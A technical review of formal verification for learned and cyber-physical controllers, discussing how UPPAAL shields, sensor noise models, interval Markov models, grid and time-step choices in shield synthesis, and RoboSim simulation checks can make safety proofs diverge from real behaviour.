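UPPAAL's proof of a shield covers only the stored integers. In the simulations, the controller uses the shield to choose its actions, but the car moves according to the continuous equations. The proof therefore applies to the car only as far as the car's stored position matches its true one.

With one digit after the decimal point, the stored position can be about 2 metres off to the side after a 20-metre drive. If the stored positions leave 3 metres between the car and a parked vehicle, the shield may permit the action even though the true gap is only 1 metre.

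With a long sensing period, the readings can miss a collision entirely, so the shield permits the action that causes it.

A wider safety margin can compensate for these errors. Suppose the stored distance is never wrong by more than *e* metres and the shield keeps it at *D* + *e* or more. Then:

true distance ≥ stored distance − *e* ≥ (*D* + *e*) − *e* = *D*

The sensor-error query can help the modeller choose the extra margin *e*. If errors above a threshold are very rare, that threshold is a reasonable value for *e*. This value is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the query only samples possible drives. The margin can also become impractically large when the sensing period is long.

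Checking the policy after training might not reveal the fault. Gu verifies a trained policy with a query that checks whether it can ever collide or leave the road, but this query also uses the stored integers. A policy trained in one of the faulty settings could pass this check with a full proof and still come too close to another vehicle in the continuous simulation. This is a good reason to compare the stored and continuous values before training.

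Other shields have the same limitation. UPPAAL's adaptive cruise control example, in which a car keeps a safe distance from the one ahead, also leaves out the continuous part of the model before computing a strategy.

One alternative is COSHY, a separate version of UPPAAL that divides continuous variables into cells and computes a shield, which lists the permitted actions for each cell. The documentation's example is a water tank with 5 locations in its state machine and 24 ranges of water level, which makes 120 cells. Dividing the five continuous variables of Gu's car into 24 ranges each would make almost 8 million cells, even without the obstacles. COSHY also uses approximation, so its shields need checking too.

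Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements for real robots should cover continuous states and actions, and they develop shields for this purpose. Such a shield avoids the mismatch caused by storing the car's state as integers, but it still relies on accurate readings.

### What 100 clean drives show

In the third setting, none of the 100 drives crossed the unsafe-distance line. If each drive independently crosses it with probability *p*, the probability that none of the 100 does is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

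| True probability of a crossing per drive | Chance of 100 clean drives |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − ¹⁰⁰√0.05 ≈ 0.0295

So the car could still come too close in about 3% of drives, or one in 34. A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of clean drives (the "rule of three"). Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean drives. UPPAAL uses the Clopper–Pearson method, whose two-sided interval would have an upper limit of 3.6%.

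Budde (2025) calls a statistical model checker sound if it returns an interval of limited width that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. Gu's plots don't include such an interval. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the tool also reports a confidence interval if the user adds a condition to the simulation query, such as a distance below 3 × `TD`.

The 3% limit also applies only to random driving under the shield. UPPAAL chooses among the permitted actions with equal probability, whereas a trained policy always chooses the action with the best score. If passing close to another vehicle saves time, the policy might do it on every drive, so a low rate of crossings before training doesn't guarantee a low rate afterwards.

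### How long the checks and the training took

Gu ran the experiments on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro chip. The safe-path and goal queries together took less than 3 seconds, and computing the shield took 34.8 seconds. Gu gives no time for the sensor-error query.

Gu then trained the car with and without a shield. For the rewards, Gu used either an ordinary formula or a reward automaton, a state machine that changes the rewards for safety, progress and comfort according to the situation.

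| Shield | Reward | Time to compute shield | Training time | Episodes | Training time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Automaton | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 | 0.76 s |
| Yes | Formula | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 | 0.80 s |
| No | Automaton | None | 15.1 s | 20 | 0.76 s |
| No | Formula | None | 310.8 s | 500 | 0.62 s |

Training with the formula and no shield took about 20 times as long as the other three, but it had 25 times as many episodes, so each episode was slightly faster. Gu attributes the longer total time to the lack of a shield and to a reward that guides the search less efficiently.

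This explanation works if the learner needed 500 episodes. In their earlier study, Gu and colleagues kept adding episodes until the trained policy passed verification, and Gu may have done the same here. But Gu doesn't explain the choice of 20 and 500 episodes and gives only one time for each combination. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the chosen number of episodes.

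The path queries may also take longer than 3 seconds on other models. Gu presumably timed them on the model used for training, which has a shield and therefore a safe path. Only a negative answer would save training time, and it could take longer because UPPAAL would have to search every reachable state.

The earlier study by Gu and colleagues has the same gap, because all ten of its scenarios had a safe path. In the slowest scenario, the safe-path query took 3.2 seconds, about a ninth as long as the shield. In four of the others, the query took longer than the shield, though neither took more than 0.4 seconds.

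### Does pre-analysis save training time?

In the abstract, Gu claims that pre-analysis "saves time if bugs exist". The experiment doesn't measure this because Gu trained the car only in the third setting. In the two faulty settings, a learner might have trained more slowly or learned to drive dangerously, but it might also have coped with the errors. Testing the claim directly would require training a policy in each setting and running all three in the continuous simulation. Even the slowest training took only about five minutes, so early detection could not have saved much time here.

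The paper also reports no result from the sensor-error query, the step that is supposed to save the most work. Gu's procedure runs this query first so that the user can avoid computing a shield for a faulty model. The reported test instead measures distances under a shield, so UPPAAL had to compute the shield before the test could expose the fault.

Gu also knew what the faults were, and cutting four digits to one is a drastic change. Finding an unknown fault in someone else's model or repeating the experiment in other traffic scenarios would be a harder test.

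Neither Gu nor anyone else appears to have published such a test since. Gu manages *SATISFIES*, a research project running from 2024 to 2026 whose partners include Volvo Cars and the driving software company Zenseact. The project aims to make it practical to verify and automatically design driving controllers for industrial problems, but its description does not mention repeating the left-turn experiment. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* applies model checking to a driving agent's decisions while it drives. This may prevent a dangerous action, but it can't save training time because the agent has already been trained.

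## Sensor noise: an overtaking car and a perception model built from data

Gu's experiment left out sensor noise, but an earlier driving study gives some evidence of how wrong sensor readings affect a plan that has passed a check. In *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*, Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021) used a model checker to plan every manoeuvre of a simulated car on a two-lane rural road. The car does not learn, although the paper notes that reinforcement learning could handle the same task.

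### A counterexample as a driving plan

The model checker, Spin, works on models with a finite number of states, so the road has to be represented as a grid. Pagojus and colleagues divided each lane into cells 21 metres long, because a manoeuvre takes about three seconds and a car at the normal speed of 25.2 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. The program converts each measured distance into a cell number and inserts the numbers into a template for the Spin model.

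The car always occupies cell 10, and its actions change the positions of the other vehicles relative to it. When it accelerates, it covers two cells in one step. The other vehicles each cover one, so a vehicle ahead gets one cell closer and an oncoming vehicle gets three cells closer.

Pagojus and colleagues then gave Spin the property that the car never completes an overtake, which they wanted to be false. Spin's counterexample is a list of actions that takes the car past the slower vehicles and back into its lane without a collision. The simulated car carries out these actions.

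An oncoming vehicle could be at either end of its cell, which changes the time left for overtaking by up to three seconds. The model therefore has a "danger zone" that keeps the car out of the cells next to the oncoming vehicle.

The search took about 20 milliseconds, but Spin needed about three seconds to compile each new model, so the simulation paused during planning.

### How the twelve runs ended

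Pagojus and colleagues ran the simulation twelve times, each time until something went wrong. The car completed 2,672 overtakes over 525 kilometres, with a median of 40.6 kilometres per run. Spin produced a plan every time one was needed.

| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sensors showed a gap between two vehicles where there was none | 6 |
| Sensors showed a vehicle where there was none | 3 |
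| Sensors put two vehicles in the same cell | 2 |
| The car spun after a steering failure | 1 |

Wrong readings therefore ended eleven of the twelve runs, or about one in every 240 overtakes.

Spin's proof covers only the positions it receives. If the sensor readings show vehicles in cells 11 and 13 but miss a third in cell 12, Spin can correctly prove that cell 12 is free in the model, and the car will drive into the third vehicle.

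The grid can also magnify a small error. Suppose two vehicles are 41 and 62 metres ahead, in neighbouring cells that cover 21 to 42 metres and 42 to 63 metres. If the sensor measures the second distance as 63.5 metres, an error of 1.5 metres, that vehicle moves to the next cell and leaves an empty cell 21 metres long between the two vehicles.

All eleven sensor failures involved vehicles in the car's normal lane, where the model had no danger zone. Adding one would have made overtaking much harder. The simulator left zero to three empty cells between successive vehicles in that lane, with equal probability. With a margin of one cell on each side, the car could have used only the three-cell gaps, roughly a quarter of the total. The existing danger zone already sometimes blocked the car's only way back into its lane, so Pagojus and colleagues added a fallback model without the zone for such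 emergencies.

We can infer little about real sensors from the failure rate, because Pagojus and colleagues attribute the errors to how Unity, the game engine behind the simulation, implements its laser range finder. This makes the errors a silent fault in the simulation model, and a learner trained in it would have encountered the same false gaps.

### A braking rule with and without noise

A smaller example shows how much noise can change a result. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so it must start braking while the wall is more than 10 metres away. A sensor measures the distance every 0.2 seconds, or every 2 metres of travel, and the car brakes at the first reading of 12 metres or less.

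Suppose the readings come at true distances of 15, 13 and 11 metres. Without noise, the car brakes at 11 metres and stops with a metre to spare. The rule works for any other starting position, because there is always a reading between 10 and 12 metres. A model checker could therefore prove that the crash probability is zero.

Now suppose the sensor has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The car crashes if all its readings up to that point are above 12 metres.

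| True distance | Error that gives a reading above 12 m | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Anything above −3 m | 99.9% |
| 13 m | Anything above −1 m | 84.1% |
| 11 m | Anything above +1 m | 15.9% |

If the errors are independent, the crash probability is:

0.999 × 0.841 × 0.159 ≈ 0.133

So a rule with a proof of safety crashes in about 13% of approaches.

However, the errors may not be independent. A badly calibrated sensor could read too high by the same amount throughout an approach. The car would then crash whenever that error exceeded 1 metre, which has a probability of 15.9%. The difference between independent and constant errors is much larger for a sensor that takes a reading every 0.05 seconds, with its last useful reading at 10.5 metres.

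| Sensing period | No noise | Independent errors | Same error throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0% | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.05 seconds | 0% | 0.09% | 6.7% |

When sensor errors are independent, the extra readings from a faster sensor give the car more chances to brake in time. An error that persists affects all of those readings, so the faster sensor helps much less.

### Adding noise to the model

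One remedy is to add the sensor's error probabilities to the model before checking it. The checker then calculates or estimates the probability of a crash, such as the 13% above.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes its perception error probabilities from test results for TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images. One of the five position classes had 398 test images. The network classified 101 of them correctly and never chose two of the four wrong classes, so the model gives those two errors a probability of zero. But an error with a probability of 0.7% could be absent from 398 images, and the checker would then treat it as impossible.

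### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The other remedy is to set bounds on the errors and check the worst case. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process gives a single probability for each next state, given the current state and action, while the interval version gives a range, such as 0.05 to 0.15. The true probabilities can lie anywhere in their ranges, as long as they add up to 1 for each state and action.

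The checker looks for the values that make a crash most likely and those that make it least likely. Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in two successive images, and each miss has a probability between 5% and 15%. The crash probability is then between 0.05² = 0.25% and 0.15² = 2.25%.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that such ranges also arise when a reinforcement learner builds its own model of the environment from limited data.

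Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the ranges for an obstacle detector in three steps:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, they count how often the detector saw the obstacle and calculate a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. They widen each interval, because the detection probability can change between the near and far ends of a bin.

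Choosing a bin size involves a trade-off. Suppose there are 20 bins and the modeller wants 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct. Each interval then needs 99.75% confidence. If the detector saw the obstacle in all 100 images from one bin, the interval runs from 93.5% to 100%. Dividing every bin into four leaves only 25 images in each and requires higher confidence per bin, so the lower limit drops to 72%.

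The intervals for large bins need more widening. In one of the paper's tests, the true detection probability was 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. For a bin covering this stretch, an interval of 45–55% would have to widen by about 24 percentage points on each side, to roughly 20–80%. In practice, the detector's true probabilities are unknown, so Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how much the probability changes across a bin by fitting a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data.

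They call the resulting model "conservative" because, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of a safe drive lies within the range the checker returns. The proof assumes that the widening is at least as large as the real change within each bin, and that the model includes everything the car and its controller can do.

### Testing the ranges on an emergency brake

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that brakes only while it detects an obstacle. They first used an artificial detector with known probabilities. The full method's range contained the observed safety rate for every bin width they tried. Without the third step, the range contained that rate only for very small bins.

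They then used YOLO11, an object-detection network, in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 data points by driving towards a parked car 500 times at 6 metres per second. In 500 separate test drives that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability was probably between 62% and 70%. The full method's range was consistent with this for every bin width, but the prediction of a model with single probabilities never was.

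This is good evidence that single probabilities can mislead, but the ranges were quite wide for large bins. The car also crashed in two thirds of its drives, so the test doesn't show whether the method can give useful ranges for a car that rarely crashes. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the Clopper–Pearson method assumes independent observations, while each approach produced about 360 images and successive images look much alike.

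A shield for a learner can use such ranges too. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) gives an example with two possible states, in which an action is safe only in the first. Before an observation, the probability of the first state is between 40% and 60%. The observation has a probability of 70–90% in the first state and 20–40% in the second, so it raises the probability of the first state to between 54% and 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% blocks the action because the lower limit is 54%. The midpoints of the ranges would have given 73%, and the shield would have allowed the action. Scarbro and Mangal's method was too slow for their largest models, so for those they used a faster version without the same guarantee.

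### Errors that persist

Neither remedy automatically accounts for errors that persist from one reading to the next. In Cleaveland and colleagues' model, the detection probability depends only on the car's current state, so a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose a car has five images in which to detect an obstacle, and the probability of a miss is between 5% and 15%. The model's worst-case crash probability is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. But suppose the detector misses the obstacle in all five images on one approach out of ten, and in none on the other nine. Its average miss rate is 10%, which is within the range, yet the car crashes 10% of the time.

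Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in a simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system. When the car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle more often improved safety only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. With a jaywalking pedestrian, however, frequent brief losses of tracking were dangerous because Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

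A noise model can include this kind of memory. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues fitted one to recorded driving data. Its probability of detecting an object depends on whether the object was detected a moment earlier. With errors typical of a camera alone, the simulated car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. With errors typical of a laser scanner, it never did. But the model draws each position error independently, so it would not reproduce the constant calibration error in the braking example. It also produces no false detections, so it could not reproduce the three overtaking failures caused by vehicles that were not there.

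Bounding the size of the error handles persistent errors more directly. In the braking example, suppose the modeller assumes that no reading is wrong by more than 3 metres and raises the braking threshold from 12 to 15 metres. A checker can then prove that the car always stops in time, even if every reading is 3 metres too high. The remaining risk is an error above 3 metres, which has a probability of about 1 in 740 for a single reading. The drawback is that the car may brake when the wall is still 18 metres away.

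For more complicated sensors, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) estimates error bounds that hold for a whole run with a chosen confidence. The method treats each recorded run as one observation, which allows errors within a run to depend on each other. Such bounds can become too loose to prove anything useful, so the method calculates separate ones for different regions of the state space, such as those where the sensor is less accurate.

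Both remedies also depend on the conditions in which the data was collected. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives TaxiNet's results in bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft in one position and heading class, the network was correct 964 times in bright light and chose one particular wrong heading 44 times. In the dark, it was correct 499 times and chose that wrong heading 621 times. Ranges based on the bright images would not cover the results in the dark.

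In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore collect new data where the system will operate and calculate how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old ranges. Their method distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in two case studies. However, its score is the median across all states, so the ranges could be wrong for almost half the states without lowering the score much.

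## A bouncing ball: when the checker's own step size misleads

A model checker that handles continuous motion has its own settings, such as a time step and a grid, and poor settings can make it give a wrong answer about a correct environment model. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, where they used two methods to compute a shield for a player who has to keep a simulated ball bouncing. At coarse settings, one method missed a real danger and the other reported a danger that did not exist.

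### The ball and the player

The ball's state is its height *p* in metres and its velocity *v* in metres per second, which is positive when the ball rises. In the air, the height changes at rate *v* and the velocity changes at −9.81 metres per second squared. The ball starts at rest, 7 to 10 metres up. At each bounce it reverses direction and keeps a random 85–97% of its speed.

Every 0.1 seconds, the player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit works only at a height of 4 metres or more. If the ball is rising at speed *v*, the hit sends it down at a random speed between 4 + 0.9*v* and 4 + *v* metres per second. If it is falling at less than 4 metres per second, the hit increases its speed to 4 metres per second.

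The safety property is that the ball never goes dead. A ball is dead when its height is at most 1 centimetre and its speed is at most 1 metre per second. The learner loses 1 point for each hit and 1,000 for a dead ball, so it should hit as rarely as it safely can during a 120-second run. Brorholt and colleagues first trained a learner without a shield. It hit the ball about 48 times per run, but its strategy was not safe despite the large penalty.

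The ball can become impossible to save long before it is dead. In the worst case, each peak is only 0.85² ≈ 72% as high as the last. A ball that starts at 7 metres then rises to 5.1 metres after the first bounce and 3.7 metres after the second, where the player can no longer reach it. The player therefore has to hit it before the second bounce. With the smallest possible losses, the ball stays within reach until the tenth bounce. A shield has to work backwards from the dead ball to find the states where it can no longer be saved.

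### Computing the shield on a grid

Brorholt and colleagues compute the shield in five steps:

1. They divide the possible heights and velocities into equal cells.
2. In each cell, they pick *n* × *n* evenly spaced starting points.
3. From each point, they simulate 0.1 seconds for each action, using the most harmful random outcome.
4. They record the cells in which the ball ends up.
5. They treat the recorded moves as a game and work out from which cells the player can always keep the ball alive.

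The real cells are tiny, but this example uses a large one because it is easier to follow. It covers heights from 0 to 1 metre and velocities from −9 to −8 metres per second. The ball is too low to hit, so both actions have the same result. With *n* = 2, the starting points are the four corners (the upper ones lie just below 1 metre).

| Starting height | Starting velocity | During the 0.1 seconds | Final height | Final velocity |
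|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −8 m/s | Bounces at once | 0.63 m | 5.82 m/s |
| 0 m | −9 m/s | Bounces at once | 0.72 m | 6.67 m/s |
| 1 m | −8 m/s | Keeps falling | 0.15 m | −8.98 m/s |
| 1 m | −9 m/s | Keeps falling | 0.05 m | −9.98 m/s |

These results lie in four different cells, but the ball can reach two more. From the middle of the cell, at 0.5 metres and −8.5 metres per second, it bounces partway through the period and is rising at 7.28 metres per second when the period ends. If it bounces right at the end of the period, it can be rising at more than 8 metres per second. The checker finds only the first of these extra cells with 16 starting points (*n* = 4), but finds both with 25 (*n* = 5).

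In the game, the player picks an action and an opponent picks any of the cells recorded as results of that action. The algorithm first marks every cell that contains a dead ball as unsafe. It then marks each cell in which every action could lead to an unsafe cell, and repeats this step until a pass marks no new cells. The algorithm always reaches this fixed point because the number of cells is finite. In the remaining cells, the shield permits only the actions whose recorded results are all safe.

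The example cell ends up unsafe. Even the highest-energy ball in the cell rises to only 3.7 metres after the worst possible bounce, so the two missed results do no harm. In another cell, a missed result could be the only dangerous one, and the shield would then permit an action it should forbid.

### The results

For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues computed the moves between cells with JuliaReach, a tool for rigorous reachability analysis. JuliaReach encloses all the states the ball could reach from a cell instead of trying individual points. It advances in short time steps and calculates a set for each step. Each set may be larger than necessary, but it never leaves out a reachable state.

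| Cell size | Method | Setting | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling | *n* = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling | *n* = 4 | 2 min 14 s | At least 99.9999% safe |
| 0.02 | Sampling | *n* = 16 | 11 min 3 s | At least 99.9999% safe |
| 0.01 | Sampling | *n* = 2 | 16 min 49 s | At least 99.9999% safe |
| 0.01 | Sampling | *n* = 4 | 19 min | At least 99.9999% safe |
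| 0.01 | JuliaReach | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Proven safe |

The percentages come from simulation. Brorholt and colleagues let a player choose at random among the permitted actions for a million episodes, because a trained player might avoid danger by itself and so not test the shield. This is a much larger test than the 100 drives in Gu's study. However, at the stated 99% confidence, a million clean episodes support a lower limit of only about 99.9995%, the figure the paper gives for its other models. A limit of 99.9999% would take about 5 million clean episodes.

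### Missed danger and false alarms

The only error sampling can make is to miss moves that the ball could make. With *n* = 2, it records at most four cells for each action, but a bounce can spread the results over more. To measure how often sampling misses a move, Brorholt and colleagues simulated one period from each of 100 million random states. With *n* = 3 and cells no larger than 1, the recorded moves included the actual result more than 99% of the time. A missed move usually does not matter because neighbouring cells tend to permit the same actions.

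JuliaReach makes the opposite error. Each of its sets covers the ball's whole movement during a time step. At 11 metres per second, the ball moves 2.2 centimetres in 0.002 seconds, more than the height of two cells, and gravity changes its velocity by about two cells. The sets can therefore extend into unsafe cells that the ball would not reach. Halving the time step halves both changes, which probably explains why the verdict changed. With cells of size 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy existed, although the sampling method produced a shield that passed its million-episode test.

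The grid can also cause false alarms, whichever method is used. Suppose a cell contains heights from 0 to 1 metre and upward velocities from 8 to 9 metres per second. A ball at 0.9 metres rising at 8.4 metres per second peaks at 4.5 metres, where the player can hit it. A ball on the ground rising at 8 metres per second peaks at only 3.3 metres. The shield treats both as lost because they share a cell.

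The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for an electrical converter that must keep its output between 14.5 and 15.5 volts. With cells of size 0.05 and *n* = 2, the shield passed the simulation test. With *n* = 3 or 4, the method found more of the possible moves and classified the start state as unsafe. With cells of size 0.02, the shield passed for all three values of *n*. The first shield probably existed only because sparse sampling had missed moves that would have triggered a false alarm. A modeller who refined only the sampling could easily have concluded that the converter model was faulty.

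Smaller cells are not the only remedy. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe the same ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity. For a ball with a mass of 1 kilogram, the energy is:

*E* = 9.81*p* + ½*v*²

The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so a ball cannot drift into a lower energy range just because the grid is coarse. Using energy as a grid variable reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. However, a grid of energy and height marked every cell unsafe, because these two quantities do not show whether the ball is rising or falling.

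### Repeating the check with a finer step

If a rigorous check reports danger, the modeller can halve the checker's time step and run the check again without changing anything else. If the answer changes to "safe", as it did for the ball, the first answer was a false alarm. The second answer is reliable because the method never leaves out a reachable state.

If the result is still "unsafe", either the model or the check could be at fault. Suppose someone types 14 metres instead of 4 as the minimum height for a hit. The ball starts at no more than 10 metres and can never gain energy without a hit, so the check reports danger however small its time step. The modeller can confirm the fault by simulating a few ordinary runs, which all end with a dead ball. The check also reports danger with the correct model and a time step of 0.002 seconds, but in simulation a sensible player can keep the ball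 bouncing.

| Evidence | If it indicates safety | If it indicates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled shield | An estimate, because sampling may have missed a move | Possibly a false alarm caused by the grid |
| Rigorous enclosure | A proof about the model | Possibly a false alarm caused by the time step or grid |
| One simulated run | Covers only that run | Real in the model, if the simulation is accurate |

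The matching test for the sampling method is to increase *n* when the answer is "safe". If the answer changes to "unsafe", the modeller should also try smaller cells before blaming the model, as the converter example shows.

Repeating a check can be slow. For the ball, halving the time step increased the computing time by about two thirds, from 24.5 to 41 hours. Halving the cell size quadruples the number of cells, and with *n* = 4 it made the sampling method about eight times slower.

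*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that automates the halving. It starts with a large time step, halves it only where it cannot prove safety, and tries larger steps again later. For a heat-flow model with 200 variables, it took 28 steps and 0.18 seconds, while two established methods with a fixed time step took 4.7 and 9 seconds. It works only for linear systems without sudden changes such as bounces, though Bjørn and colleagues plan to extend it to hybrid systems.

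They also warn that smaller steps do not always help, because more steps mean more accumulated error. As a simple illustration, suppose a step of length *h* adds an error of *ch*² from the motion within it and a fixed error *r* from simplifying the shape of the set. Over a total time *T* there are *T*/*h* steps, so the total error is:

(*T*/*h*) × (*ch*² + *r*) = *Tch* + *Tr*/*h*

Halving *h* halves the first part but doubles the second. Below a certain step length, further halving makes the enclosure worse, and a false alarm could persist no matter how many times *h* is halved.

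A more conclusive test also calculates an inner set, which contains only states the system can reach. If this set touches the unsafe region, the system can reach an unsafe state. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) refine an inner and an outer set together until either the inner set touches the unsafe region or the outer set no longer does. Their method is also limited to linear systems.

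Some tools for hybrid systems allow a controlled number of false alarms. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), in *ProbReach*, enlarge the unsafe region by a margin called delta, which makes reachability decidable for virtually any hybrid system. In *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014), a "safe" answer involves no error, while "delta-unsafe" means that the system would be unsafe after numerical changes no larger than delta. The modeller can repeat the check with a smaller delta. If even a tiny change would make the system unsafe, it may be wise to treat the warning as real, since a physical ball never matches its equations exactly.

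UPPAAL can also raise false alarms in its symbolic queries. If a model contains stopwatches, the tool searches a larger set of states than the model can reach. It may then report that a property is "maybe satisfied" and return a run that the model cannot produce.

### What UPPAAL Coshy adds

In the original study, the researchers had to write the sampling code for each model by hand. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into UPPAAL, so a user can request a shield with a single query that gives the safety property and the grid. Coshy allows cell sizes to differ between variables and decision periods to vary in length. A companion program merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions, which makes the shield small enough for a robot's onboard computer.

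| Model | Cells | Time to compute shield | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Electrical converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |

Brorholt and colleagues then trained a learner only to minimise the number of hits. Without the shield, it never hit the ball, and the ball went dead in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, it hit the ball about 35 times per run, and the ball never went dead. At 99% confidence, the probability of a dead ball with the shield is therefore at most 0.053% per run.

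This is still an estimate, and in one respect Coshy is less conservative than the original method. The 2023 version used the most harmful random outcome, while Coshy draws random outcomes from the model and lets the user choose how many times to repeat each simulation. Suppose a cell has nine starting points with 20 simulations each, and every simulation has a 1% chance of a dangerous outcome. The chance that all 180 simulations miss it is 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%. If the chance per simulation were 0.1%, they would all miss it about 84% of the time.

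Coshy also relies on UPPAAL's simulator to compute and test the shield, so both steps are worth repeating with a tighter error limit.

The user can introduce errors too. According to UPPAAL's documentation, leaving a state variable out of the grid may produce an invalid strategy. The ball can also leave the grid, which happens in the example when it falls faster than 13 metres per second. By default, Coshy then stops with an error. The user can instead declare the states outside the grid unsafe, so that the shield forbids hits that would make the ball too fast. If the user declares those states safe, the shield permits such hits, and the calculation does not check what happens to the ball afterwards.

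Sampling can still support a guarantee in some settings. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses samples to estimate probability ranges, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for an obstacle detector, and builds shields from them that are safe with high confidence. Coshy does not calculate such ranges for its cells.

### Shielding before or after learning

A shield can restrict the learner during training or correct the actions of a trained policy. In their 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues found that shielding during training gave better results. In a task where a car follows another as closely as possible, the policy trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the policy corrected afterwards. A policy trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield later forbids, and the replacement actions can work poorly with the rest of the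 policy.

Larger penalties for unsafe behaviour made the unshielded learners safer but did not guarantee safety, so they were not a substitute for a shield. The learners with the lowest costs had small penalties and broke the safety rules.

Using the shield during training also makes its errors matter more. If a coarse grid wrongly forbids an action, the learner never tries it, so it cannot discover that the action would have been useful. The training log would show a policy that hits the ball more often than necessary, but no error.

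## RoboSim: checking that a simulation's cycle fits the robot's design

The player in the bouncing-ball game acts every 0.1 seconds because the rules of the game set that period. Robot designers often start without a fixed period. They draw a diagram of how the robot should react to events whenever they occur, such as "if there is an obstacle, stop and turn", and then someone writes a simulation that runs in cycles. In each cycle, the simulation reads the sensors, works out the robot's reaction, sends commands to the motors and waits. The cycle length is therefore both the sensing period and the decision period.

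A simulation with a badly chosen cycle can lose, delay or merge events. Suppose a robot with a one-second cycle bumps into a chair after 0.3 seconds and again after 0.7 seconds. If the bump sensor reports only its current state, the reading at 1 second misses both bumps. If the sensor stores a bump until the next reading, the robot reacts to the first one 0.7 seconds late and treats both bumps as one.

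*Verified Simulation for Robotics* (Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to check whether a cyclic simulation agrees with the robot's design. Programmers usually write such simulations by hand, so when a simulated robot misbehaves, either the design or the simulation code could be at fault. The paper argues that if the code agrees with the design, the problem must be in the design. This is true of the control software, but the simulated physics could still be wrong.

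### Two diagrams and a tick

The design is a diagram in a language called RoboChart, and the simulation is a diagram in RoboSim. Both diagrams show state machines but treat time differently.

| | RoboChart (design) | RoboSim (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | An event that can trigger a reaction at any time | A true-or-false value, read once per cycle |
| Motor command | Runs when the robot calls it | Goes out after the cycle's calculations |
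| Waiting | Any number of time units | A whole number of cycles |

To compare the diagrams, a program called RoboTool translates both into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes). CSP is a process algebra, a notation that describes each part of a system by the events it can take part in. Parts that share an event can only perform it together. The dialect used here, tock-CSP, marks each passing time unit with an event called `tock`, so waiting two time units means performing `tock` twice. FDR, a model checker for CSP, then searches the combined behaviour.

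### An obstacle-avoiding robot

The main example is a small robot with the following design:

1. The robot starts driving forward and waits for one time unit.
2. When it detects an obstacle, it resets a clock, stops, and pauses for either 0 or 1 time units. The design leaves this choice open.
3. It starts turning.
4. When the clock reaches the time needed for the turn, the robot returns to step 1.

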